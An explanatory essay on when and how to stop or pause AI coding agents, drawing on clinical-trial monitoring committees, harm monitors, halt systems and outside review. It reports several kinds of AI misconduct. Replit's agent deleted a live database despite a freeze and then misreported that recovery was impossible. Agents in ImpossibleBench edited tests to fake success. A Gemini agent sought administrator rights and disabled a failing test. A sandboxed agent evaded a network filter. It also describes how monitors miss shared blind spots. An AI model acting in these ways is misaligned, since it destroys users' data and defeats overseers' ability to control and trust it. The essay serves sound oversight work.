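People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing the beats saved lives. It assigned patients to encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo, according to *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, a review of what such trials mean for drug safety.

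Every patient first tried the drugs and entered the main comparison only if a drug suppressed their extra heartbeats. By 30 March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 patients had passed this stage. Everyone assigned to a drug or a placebo had therefore already shown an improved heart tracing. After an average of ten months, 33 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died of a disturbed heart rhythm or survived a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 of the 725 on a placebo. Counting deaths from all causes, 56 patients died on the drugs and 22 on a placebo. The investigators discontinued both drugs.

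A doctor who watched only the tracings would have continued the treatment. An agent that deletes the records behind a failing test misleads its user in the same way, because the number of failures falls while the agent does damage. A harm monitor therefore needs a separate measure from the one that tracks success, and good progress on the task should not offset a bad reading on the harm measure.

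### Why the check has to come first

The first death on flecainide couldn't show that the drug was harmful, because patients on the placebo were dying too. The investigators had to compare death rates between the two groups, and they needed more than 1,400 patients to see the difference. A company can compare versions of an agent the same way across thousands of runs. If a new version of the model touches files outside its project in 9 runs per 1,000 and the old one did so in 3, the company has grounds to withdraw the new version.

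Knowing how often agents cause harm does not prevent the next database deletion. A single deletion shows that harm has occurred, without any comparison group, but by then the records are gone. To prevent the loss, a check has to happen after the model requests an action and before the scaffold runs it.

A coding agent's command can be checked for harm before it runs. Clinical trials rarely allow such a check, because most patients who take a pill will be fine and nobody can tell in advance which ones won't be.

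### When a pause is worth its cost

Suppose an action has a probability p of causing a loss L, and a pause to ask someone costs D in delay and attention. If the scaffold runs the action immediately, the expected loss is p × L. If it pauses, and the person reliably refuses harmful actions, the cost is D whether or not the action was harmful. The value of the action itself drops out, because a harmless action goes ahead in either case, only later. The scaffold should therefore pause if

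p × L > D

An agent is about to run a clean-up command on a company's live database. The command has a 0.002 chance of destroying something important, which would cost $50,000, and a pause costs $30. The expected loss is 0.002 × $50,000 = $100, which is more than the cost of a pause, so the scaffold should pause. Over 1,000 such commands, the pauses would cost $30,000 and prevent an average of two losses, worth $100,000. At these costs, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of a loss is above $30/$50,000 = 0.0006, or about one in 1,700.

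Reducing L is often cheaper than pausing. If the scaffold can take a backup for $1 and restoring it would limit the loss to $2,000, the expected loss after the backup is 0.002 × $2,000 = $4. The agent can then run the command without waking anybody. Backups don't help when a secret is exposed, though. The owner can cancel a leaked key, but anyone who has already used it to read data will still know what they read.

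### How poorly anyone knows the probability

The 0.002 in this example is invented, and real estimates would not be much more reliable. The expected loss would be $1,000 if the true probability were ten times higher, but only $10 if it were ten times lower, and then the pause would be a waste.

Collecting evidence takes a long time when harm is rare. The calculation that gave 59 successful runs for E-valuator also applies here. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of harm is below 0.0006, a team would need about 5,000 independent commands of the same kind without a harmful result. A team might have run that many commands to delete temporary files, but no team has run that many to restructure a particular company's customer database.

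The loss is usually easier to estimate, at least roughly, because it depends on what the agent can reach and whether a copy exists. In many cases, this is enough to decide whether to pause without estimating the probability of harm. If an action can destroy at most $5 of value, a $30 pause is never justified. If it can permanently destroy $50,000 of data, the user would need the 5,000 harmless examples to justify skipping the pause, so the scaffold should ask by default.

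For everything in between, a monitor can help by flagging suspicious actions. A hypothetical monitor might flag 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. The table shows how it would perform on 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, based on the figures from the example.

| Policy | Pauses | Cost of pauses | Harmful actions that run | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never pause | 0 | $0 | 20 | $1,000,000 |
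| Pause every time | 10,000 | $300,000 | 0 | $300,000 |
| Pause when the monitor flags | 118 | $3,540 | 2 | about $103,500 |

Only 18 of the 118 flags, or 15%, are right. That rate is very good here, because each correct flag saves $50,000 and each wrong one costs $30, though it would be terrible for a futility monitor. If the harm monitor caught less than about 70% of the harm, pausing every time would be cheaper.

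A monitor that reads the agent's stated reasoning may not be enough to prevent harm. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives or goals, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The command is more reliable evidence because it is what will run.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had repeatedly told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it then ran a command on the live database that erased records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

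In an account that Lemkin published, the agent wrote that it had seen empty query results, "panicked" and run the command without asking. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, and this agent was wrong about something easier to check. It told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible, but he tried and succeeded.

| Safeguard | Effect on the deletion |
|---|---|
| The freeze, written in the conversation | None: the agent ran the command anyway |
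| A budget | None, unless it happened to run out first |
| A success or futility rule | None: neither considers what a command affects |
| A pause before any destructive command on live data | Prevents it, just before the command runs |
| A separate database for development | The command runs, but only on test data |
| A monitor that reviews the run afterwards | Too late |
| A backup | The deletion happens, and the data comes back |

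The pause rule would have worked here without a good estimate of p. If rebuilding the records would have cost $50,000, a $30 pause was justified as long as the chance of losing them was above about one in 1,700. An unrequested command that can erase live data during a freeze surely carries a higher risk than that.

The freeze failed because it was only an instruction to the model, like the turn limit that Claude Code users can write into a goal. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. That is a better remedy than a stricter instruction, and probably better than a pause for approval, which depends on a person reading the request properly.

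### OpenAI's pause and its halt system

An agent can also do something that no rule anticipated, and then the remaining protection is to notice quickly and stop it. OpenAI tightened its procedure for this in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more capable automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. If a breach of a critical security boundary is likely, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

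This goes further than the hormone trial's boundaries, under which the board needed some evidence of harm before it stopped the trial. Once an alarm has sounded, OpenAI's staff need evidence of safety to continue. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, goes further still and argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any training run of this kind on its most advanced models.

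The procedure had already failed once by then. On 20 September, an agent in a training task that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap in the network filter and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot reports that the automatic shutdown then failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, until someone stopped it by hand. That is five times as long as the 30-minute rule allows.

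OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it looked for the cause. It also added blocks at two independent layers of the network, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safeguards. TechSpot reports that OpenAI will not resume training the model involved and plans a new run instead.

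In November, OpenAI set out the revised arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. They include a central system for stopping its research models, which OpenAI's *Control Room* describes in more detail. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include an off switch in an experiment. 日本時事新聞 explains that the delay occurs because the servers store permissions and do not recheck them continuously, and that OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

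The 35 seconds start when a person or program decides to stop the agent. In a repeat of the September incident, detection could still take 15 minutes. If staff then investigated for the full half hour, the agent would have about 46 minutes before it stopped. An automatic stop on detection, which OpenAI now uses when a model reaches the internet, would cut that to about 16 minutes. Both times are much shorter than nearly three hours. But an agent can delete a database in seconds, so a fast stop can't replace a check before the first harmful action, though it can limit the ones that follow.

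If Control Room itself goes down, the models stop. Otherwise, they would keep running when nobody could stop them. The drawback is that a fault in the halt system interrupts safe work. A small team can get much of the same protection by giving the agent temporary credentials that expire unless a separate program renews them.

OpenAI estimates that this kind of monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, which would add about $1 to a $5 run. StopLoss would have to save more than $1 of tokens per run to justify that cost, but a harm monitor would break even by preventing one $50,000 loss in every 50,000 runs.

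### When halting does the damage

Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause harm. Suppose an agent is moving customer records from an old database to a new one, deleting each record from the old one as it goes. If the scaffold halts it halfway, each database will hold only some of the records, and the company's website may have no complete set to read from. Similarly, it can be dangerous for a patient to suddenly stop taking beta-blockers, a heart treatment.

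Halting partway through a job has a cost, and the person setting the rule should count it. Let H be the expected cost of halting now, r the chance that the agent does harm before it reaches a safe state, and L the loss if it does. A safe state is a point where the system works and someone could resume or undo the job. Halting immediately is better if r × L is greater than H. If halting the move would cost $400 in repairs, and the alarm suggests a 1% chance of a $10,000 loss in the next minute, the expected loss from finishing is only $100, so the agent should finish the move and then stop. If the alarm is that the agent is sending customer records to an unknown address, each further second adds to the loss, and the scaffold should cut the connection at once.

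Few people could make that calculation during an incident, so the safe states have to exist beforehand. Databases offer transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all, so stopping partway through one leaves the old data in place. The agent in the example could also copy all the records, check the copy, switch the website over and delete the originals last. It would then be safe to stop at any point before the deletion. The agent should pause for approval just before deleting the originals, when waiting overnight does no damage.

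Halting the model's output may not stop a command it has already launched. The scaffold also needs a way to end such commands, or at least to list those still running for the person who takes over. If the alarm is weaker, the scaffold can revoke the agent's write permission but let it keep reading, much as the hormone trial's board first warned the women and let the trial continue.

### Approvals that nobody reads

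The pause rule assumed that the person always refuses a harmful action. Someone who has approved forty harmless commands since breakfast will probably approve the forty-first without reading it. If the person catches only a share q of harmful actions, a pause prevents an expected loss of q × p × L, so it is worthwhile only if

q × p × L > D

In the example, q has to be above 30%. Below that, the $30 pause costs more than it saves, and it may also make the company wrongly believe that someone is checking.

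Asking about more actions can prevent less harm, because the number of pauses affects q. If a person is asked about all 10,000 actions in the earlier table and catches 5% of the harmful ones, the pauses stop one of the 20 harmful actions. If the same person is asked only about the 118 actions that the monitor flags and catches 90% of the harmful ones among them, the pauses stop 16. These percentages are invented, but asking only about flagged actions would still stop more harmful ones if the loss of attention were much smaller.

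OpenAI uses a filter of this kind for its own staff. 日本時事新聞 reports that employees who use Codex must, as a rule, turn on Auto-Review, which checks the agent's actions and sends any that look risky back to the user.

A request that reaches a person should state the consequence as well as the command. "Delete 1,206 customer records from the live database; no backup since Tuesday" is harder to approve absent-mindedly than a line of database code. The scaffold should work out these facts rather than rely on the agent, which may be wrong about them, as Replit's agent was about whether the data could be restored.

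A company can estimate q by occasionally inserting a harmful-looking request that the scaffold will not carry out, and recording whether the reviewer refuses it. If the reviewer refuses 4 of 20 such requests, the estimate is 20%, which is too low for the example's pauses to be worth $30 each. The company would do better to send the reviewer fewer requests or remove the agent's access to the live database.

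## Who should decide that a run must stop

An agent that has misunderstood its task is a poor judge of when it should stop, as is a second model that shares the misunderstanding or a person who approves requests without reading them. Clinical trials had a similar problem in the 1960s, when the people who ran a trial often also decided whether to end it. In 1967 an advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health proposed giving the accumulating results to a formal committee with outside experts, because people closely involved in a trial may not be objective about early signs of trouble.

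### How a data monitoring committee works

The FDA, the American drug regulator, describes the usual arrangement in *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). The sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial, normally appoints the committee, which can have as few as three members. Most are doctors who specialise in the disease, and at least one is a statistician who knows how to analyse results as they accumulate. A trial with unusually high risks may add an ethicist, and some committees include a person who has the disease or a close relative of one.

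The FDA advises sponsors to keep several kinds of people off the committee:

- Anyone whose finances depend substantially on the trial's outcome.
- Investigators who enrol patients in the trial, since knowing the early results could change whom they recruit or how closely they watch them.
- People known for strong views about the treatments, who have what the FDA calls an "intellectual" conflict of interest.
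- Anyone whose relationship with the sponsor's staff or the investigators is likely to affect their objectivity.

The committee works under a written charter, which the sponsor or the committee drafts and the other accepts. The charter sets the meeting schedule, the data format, and who may attend meetings or see the results. The two sides also agree on the stopping boundaries before anyone sees interim results, so that the results cannot influence the boundaries.

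The committee's meetings usually have an open session and a closed session. In the open session, the sponsor and investigators can discuss recruitment, dropouts and late data, but nobody presents outcomes by treatment group. In the closed session, only the committee and the statistician who prepared the analysis see how each group is doing. The FDA recommends letting the committee know which group received the drug, because members who saw only "Group A" and "Group B" could not properly weigh harm against benefit. It also prefers that the statistician take no part in managing the trial.

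The committee then makes a recommendation, most often that the trial continue as designed. It can also recommend changing the trial, suspending enrolment or stopping. It does not have to recommend stopping when a boundary is crossed. The sponsor almost always makes the final decision. LUME-Lung 2's board, for example, could only recommend ending enrolment.

The FDA's draft *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) would replace the 2006 guidance. The main change is a stronger emphasis on judging safety alongside evidence of benefit, according to a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024). The draft also covers a wider range of trials, including those whose design changes in response to results. It had not taken effect as of September 2026, when the FDA still listed the 2006 version as final.

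### Why the sponsor should not see the results

The FDA has two main reasons for letting someone other than the sponsor judge a drug trial's early results. A sponsor that has spent years developing a drug wants the trial to succeed, and knowing the early results changes how people conduct the trial, even when they mean to be fair.

If a better test for a disease appears halfway through a drug trial, the sponsor may want to use it to measure the main outcome. This is an ordinary improvement as long as the sponsor has not seen the interim results. Once it has, nobody can tell whether it chose the new test because the drug looks better that way, and no statistical correction can remove the doubt. The FDA warns that even one employee who knows the results could reveal them through a facial expression.

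Independence is a matter of degree, since the sponsor chooses and pays the members. The FDA also warns against defining independence too narrowly, because the researchers who know most about a treatment have often worked with the people testing it.

The first reason for independence applies directly to coding agents, because whoever built the agent or assigned the task usually wants the run to succeed. The second applies less directly, because a user has good reason to check an agent's progress, and doing so does not bias a comparison between treatments. But the agent is like a trial investigator in that information about the monitor can change how it works. For example, Claude Code's evaluator gives the agent reasons that can direct it to work it missed but also reveal what would satisfy the evaluator. The agent may then find it easier to write a more convincing summary than to fix the code.

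A scaffold can show the agent the ordinary test results and the list of unmet requirements while hiding the final tests, the monitor's scores and the stopping threshold.

### Four questions about any monitor

The trial arrangement raises four questions about a monitor: who appoints it, what it sees, what it may do, and whether it gains from the run finishing. A program has no salary or reputation, so the last question becomes whether its training or its owner's interests bias its verdicts.

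| Monitor | Who appoints it | What it sees | What it may do | What could bias it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | The tool's maker, by default | The history, the files and any test it runs | Declare the task complete or blocked | Training that rewards finished tasks |
| A small model from the same company | The tool's maker, by default | The conversation | End the run or send the agent back to work | Similar training, and its maker's commercial interests |
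| A separately trained monitor | The team running the agent | Whatever its builders select | Raise an alarm or stop the run | The past runs it learned from, and pressure to save money |
| A human reviewer | Usually an employer | What the scaffold displays | Refuse an action, stop the run or change the task | Deadlines and fatigue |
| An outside body | Often the company under review | What that company provides | Publish its judgement | Funding, personal ties and the need for continued access |

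An agent judging its own work has the most evidence, but any mistake it has already made affects how it interprets that evidence. If it thinks the auth.ts job is only about password login, it will probably leave expired sessions out of its final audit too. An agent may overrate or underrate its work. In the disputed claims that Yang and colleagues studied, agents mostly overstated their success, whereas in *Done, But Still Working*, Qwen3.6-27B chose to keep working on most of its correct patches. A team therefore has to measure its own agent's bias.

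When the evaluator that decides whether a run should stop is a small model from the same company as the agent, that company has a financial interest in the decision. A provider that charges by the token earns more from longer runs, while one that charges a flat subscription saves money when runs end early. This doesn't prove that a company has adjusted its evaluator to suit itself, but users cannot easily check, which is one more reason to set a budget that a program enforces.

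A separately trained monitor such as StopLoss has no stake in the task, but the team that owns it might. If a manager rewards that team for saving tokens, the team has a reason to choose a threshold that stops too many runs and to overlook the ones that would have succeeded. StopLoss also does not receive the original bug report, so it can detect an agent that is struggling but not one that is competently solving the wrong problem. A monitor for harmful actions needs the user's request too, because the user may have asked the agent to delete a database table.

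A human reviewer may know things that nobody wrote down, for example that a customer depends on an odd feature the agent is about to remove. In a small team, though, the reviewer is often the person who assigned the task and wants it finished. Asking a colleague to review the decision takes little effort and makes the review somewhat more independent.

### Different models can make the same mistakes

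A second judge helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

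Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. Much of this evidence comes from questions with fixed answers, so the overlap may differ when models judge a coding agent's patch or a long record of its work.

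A judge can miss a fault it shares with the model it is checking, as an August 2026 experiment showed using deliberately planted quirks. Fornasiere and colleagues worked with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. They built some oracles from a model fixated on Italian food and others from a model fixated on military submarines. *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports that each oracle tended to miss the fixation of the model it was built from but detected the other one. The researchers found the same pattern in 20 models trained to keep a secret word.

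A calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose three judges each accept 20% of wrong patches. If their errors are independent, all three accept a wrong patch 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. Now suppose that 12% of wrong patches rest on a misreading of the request that all three judges share, and that each judge accepts one in eleven of the rest independently. Each judge on its own still accepts 20%, but all three now accept

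0.12 + 0.88 × (1/11)³ = 12.1%

of wrong patches, about 15 times as many. Adding a hundred more judges of the same kind would not bring the rate below 12%.

Changing the evidence given to the model that decides when to stop a run is likely to help more than switching to a model from another company. A hidden test, a log of the files the agent opened, or a person trying the feature can reveal errors that don't show in a convincing transcript.

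### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside review of their models and safeguards is the closest thing AI companies have to a data monitoring committee. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed, among other dangers, whether its models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. According to a security commentator's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low". The assessment includes a review of it by Claude, the model being assessed.

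METR's staff reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept all its conclusions.

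Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

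A trial committee sees results that the sponsor cannot, whereas in this review METR saw only what Anthropic had chosen to write down. Anthropic has since changed the terms, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). On 15 October, it announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave them company computers and office space, and it has no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

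In November, METR published two more documents, based on much wider access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose that there were redactions and share its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not check much of the evidence behind those conclusions.

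In September, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR could not do this job. Gyges points out that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, that METR accepts free tokens from those companies although it refuses cash, and that some of its funding traces back to Anthropic investors. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees and that Anthropic can withdraw their access at any time.

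These are real weaknesses, but METR has been willing to disagree in public. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. Trial committees also depend on sponsors to appoint and pay them, but those sponsors answer to a regulator. A sponsor must consider whether it has to report a committee's safety finding to the FDA, and it needs the FDA's approval to sell the drug. METR can publish a criticism, but it cannot make Anthropic stop using a model. Gyges treats this lack of legal authority as the least important objection, but it may be the most important, because a company could ignore even a fully independent reviewer that had no power.

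### Speed, cost and a shortage of experts

METR took weeks to judge models that had been in use for months, and a trial committee may meet once a year. A coding agent can damage a database in seconds, so neither kind of review could stop it in time. Even in a clinical trial, the FDA accepts that a committee may have little effect if the trial finishes quickly. It suggests pausing such a trial so that the committee can review the results before the next group of patients enrols.

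The same approach works for a large batch of similar agent runs. If a company wants to update 5,000 files with a separate run for each, it can do the first 50 and have someone examine the results before starting the rest. A fault that damages one file in ten will almost certainly appear in those 50, before it has damaged about 500 files. This does not help with a single run that makes one disastrous change.

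The second objection is that monitors cost money. In one of the StopLoss tests, checks by a large model added 45% to the cost of the runs. Trials limit the cost of oversight by using it selectively. The FDA does not recommend committees for most studies and reserves them mainly for trials where patients may die or suffer serious harm, or where the treatment or the patients carry special risks. By the same reasoning, tests and a budget may be enough for an agent working on a disposable copy of a repository, while an agent that can change customer records justifies a harm monitor and a person on call.

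Qualified people are also scarce. *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees* (Hayes, 2024) reports that PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, asked the FDA to be more flexible about conflicts of interest because too few people are qualified to serve. Samsung Bioepis, a drug company, made a similar point about rare diseases and suggested that disclosing a conflict can sometimes be enough. An engineering team may face the same choice between a reviewer who understands the code because they wrote it and an independent one who would miss many of the problems. The team can keep some of the benefit of both by having the code's author explain it and the independent reviewer decide whether to stop the run.

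### Dividing the work between people and programs

People can control when runs stop without judging every run. They can write the rules beforehand and review groups of finished runs, while programs apply the rules during each run. Clinical trials divide the work in a similar way. The investigators and the monitoring committee agree on stopping boundaries, a statistician calculates whether the results have crossed them, and the committee considers what to do.

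A committee can use its judgement when a run crosses a boundary, but a program that has to wait for the committee to meet may act too late. A program should therefore be able to stop a run without waiting for approval, as it can in OpenAI's halt system, and a person should decide whether to restart it. If an unnecessary stop leaves the work in a safe state, a person can reverse it later.

A team can put these arrangements in a short charter of its own, which should answer the following:

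- Which events stop a run automatically, and which only alert a person?
- Who can lift each kind of stop? For a harm stop, this should not be only the person who assigned the task.
- What evidence do reviewers see, and which parts of it does the agent not see?
- How often does someone review finished and stopped runs?
- Who can change the rules, and when does a change take effect?

People are tempted to change a rule when it is about to stop a run they care about. The team can avoid this by applying changes only to future runs. If an emergency calls for a stricter rule at once, the team can apply it to current runs and record the exception.

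Reviewing runs in groups also makes better use of scarce reviewers. Suppose a team has 2,000 runs a week and a reviewer needs 20 minutes to read each record. Reading them all would take 667 hours, or about 17 people working full time. Reading 30 runs that the monitor flagged and 50 chosen at random would take about 27 hours. The random sample is likely to include a fault the monitor misses only if that fault is fairly common. If 5% of runs have the fault, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of including at least one of them. If one run in a thousand has it, the chance is only 5%, so for rare faults the team has to rely on programs that search every run.

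Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. They had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an AI agent first searched about 141,000 records and helped the company find three incidents. That search missed some records of runs with internet access. Staff discovered them in August while collecting material for an outside review by METR, and found a fourth incident among them.

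Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records. A first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. At a minute per record, a person would need about 77 working years to read the 9.2 million. The first scan did not depend on a model's judgement, but the review relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by other Claude models, whose blind spots it may share. People could help test for shared blind spots by reading a random sample of the records Claude cleared, though a small sample would probably miss a rare incident.

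A developer working alone has no colleague to approve resuming a stopped run and no committee to review the results. But they can write the stopping rules before the run begins, when they don't yet know how well the agent will do. If the scaffold enforces those rules, the developer is less likely to change their mind because the work seems nearly finished.

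## What the agent should hand back, and when it should ask instead

When a rule stops an agent, someone else has to decide what happens to the work, often without having seen any of it. The run can end, the scaffold can pause it, the agent can send a question and carry on with something else, or another model can take over.

### Ending, pausing, asking and passing the task on

When an agent ends a run, the files and the record remain, but anyone who continues the work has to start a new run. If the agent pauses instead, it also keeps the conversation, so the same run can continue once a person answers. If part of the task doesn't depend on the answer, the agent can ask and keep working on that part. It can also pass the task to another model, usually a stronger one, without involving a person.

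| Situation | Suitable response | Example from the auth.ts job |
|---|---|---|
| Missing credential | Ask at once, do the work that doesn't need it, then pause | One test calls a service for which the agent has no password |
| Ambiguous requirement | Ask if a wrong guess would be costly; otherwise choose and record the choice | Should an expired session show an error or the login page? |
| Failed approach | End the run, then try a stronger model or hand the task back | The agent has everything it needs, but thirty edits haven't fixed the test |
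| Risky action | Pause just before it | The agent wants to delete records from a shared database |

Passing the task to a stronger model makes sense when an approach has failed, because the stronger model may well find a bug that the first one couldn't. It doesn't help when the agent lacks a password or the authority to delete records, since the stronger model lacks them too. A new run with the same model makes sense only under the conditions for a restart. When a credential is missing, the agent loses little by asking early. Codex's "blocked" state requires three turns with the same obstacle, and the agent could use those turns to look for a way around it while waiting for an answer.

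*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes three other situations in which the agent should do more before handing anything back. If a command fails because of a temporary fault, the agent should retry it. If it can edit the code but can't run the tests, it should finish the edit and label it unverified. If the reported bug is already gone, it should check the behaviour and report the mismatch.

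### When a question is worth asking

Most requests leave something out. The 163 tasks in *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) come from real projects and leave an average of 4.5 important requirements unstated. If a task has five unstated requirements and an agent has an independent 80% chance of guessing each one correctly, it has a 33% chance of getting all five right. If the user specifies two of them, that chance rises to 51%.

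However, success often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions in *Asking What Matters* (2026), which gave them incomplete software tasks and measured the results with test suites. The researchers then trained a model, CLARITI, to prefer questions that mattered to the task and that the user could answer. It matched GPT-5's 36.8% success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

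A good question is one whose answer would change what the program does. For example, an agent could usefully ask whether an expired session should show an error or the login page, but not whether to follow the existing code style. *CONTRA* (2026) selects questions this way and uses each answer to choose the next question or to stop asking. With the same underlying model, it found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code and OpenHands, and it had a better F1 score, which also penalises unnecessary questions. These scores measure the quality of the questions, not of the finished code.

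*SWE-Clar* (2026), which tests agents on incomplete requests from simulated clients, has sensible instructions for asking questions. The agent has to inspect the existing code first, ask about one decision per message where possible, and suggest options. It also has to treat the program's current behaviour as evidence of what the client wants, but not as proof.

To decide whether to ask a question, the agent can compare the average cost of guessing with the cost of asking, much as the scaffold weighs a pause before a risky action. Suppose a guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, and correcting it later would cost $40. Guessing then costs $12 on average. If replying takes five minutes for someone paid $60 an hour, asking costs $5, so the agent should ask. If the chance of error is only 10%, guessing costs $4 on average, so the agent should pick an answer and mention it in the handover.

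### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. It timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then became somewhat shorter.

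Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Yet the experienced users also approved fewer actions individually. New users let Claude act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

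Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. The table lists the most common reasons for each kind of stop, based on a sample of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
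| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude stops because of a choice or an unclear request 48% of the time, four times as often as it stops for missing access. In a third of the interruptions, users gave Claude information or corrected it, and a well-timed question might have made some of those interruptions unnecessary.

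Claude itself sorted the reasons into groups, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. The sessions also predate /goal. These rates may not carry over to unattended runs, because an agent working overnight can't rely on a user to notice that it is slow or stuck.

### Giving the agent an honest way out

If a scaffold accepts only success, an agent with an impossible task has a reason to fake success. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents do this. It changed the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified to contradict the written specification. In one version, a test might require the same function call to return both 4 and 5. The instructions told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one. An agent could therefore pass only by cheating. Some edited the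 tests anyway, and GPT-5 once wrote an object that counted as equal to any piece of text.

On the version with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of tasks and OpenAI's o3 in 49%. When agents could immediately end the run by submitting the words "flag_for_human_intervention", GPT-5's rate fell to 9% and o3's to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated about half the time, improved much less.

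Without this exit, the instruction to stop lowered GPT-5's cheating on these tasks only from 66% to 54% compared with a looser prompt, although it lowered cheating on shorter programming problems from 92% to 1%. The scaffold sent failed submissions back for another attempt, so an agent that objected to a test still had to continue. A tool that restarts an agent until it meets a goal creates the same pressure. Zhong and colleagues recommend offering an exit because it greatly reduced cheating with relatively little loss of performance on the original, solvable tasks.

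Chen and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in October 2026. They inserted faults into 102 solvable repair tasks and marked the step at which the agent's own results showed that it needed help. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to edit a folder that only an administrator could change. By step 5, the system had blocked both its edit and its attempt to change the permissions. The agent then sought administrator rights, disabled the failing test and used all 80 of its steps.

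The researchers ran each task with and without a tool that let the agent ask a human. Using the tool filed a ticket and ended the run. These are the results for faults that needed outside help.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that hit the limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Average actions after the evidence was sufficient | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs with an unsafe request after that point | 3.89% | 0.68% |

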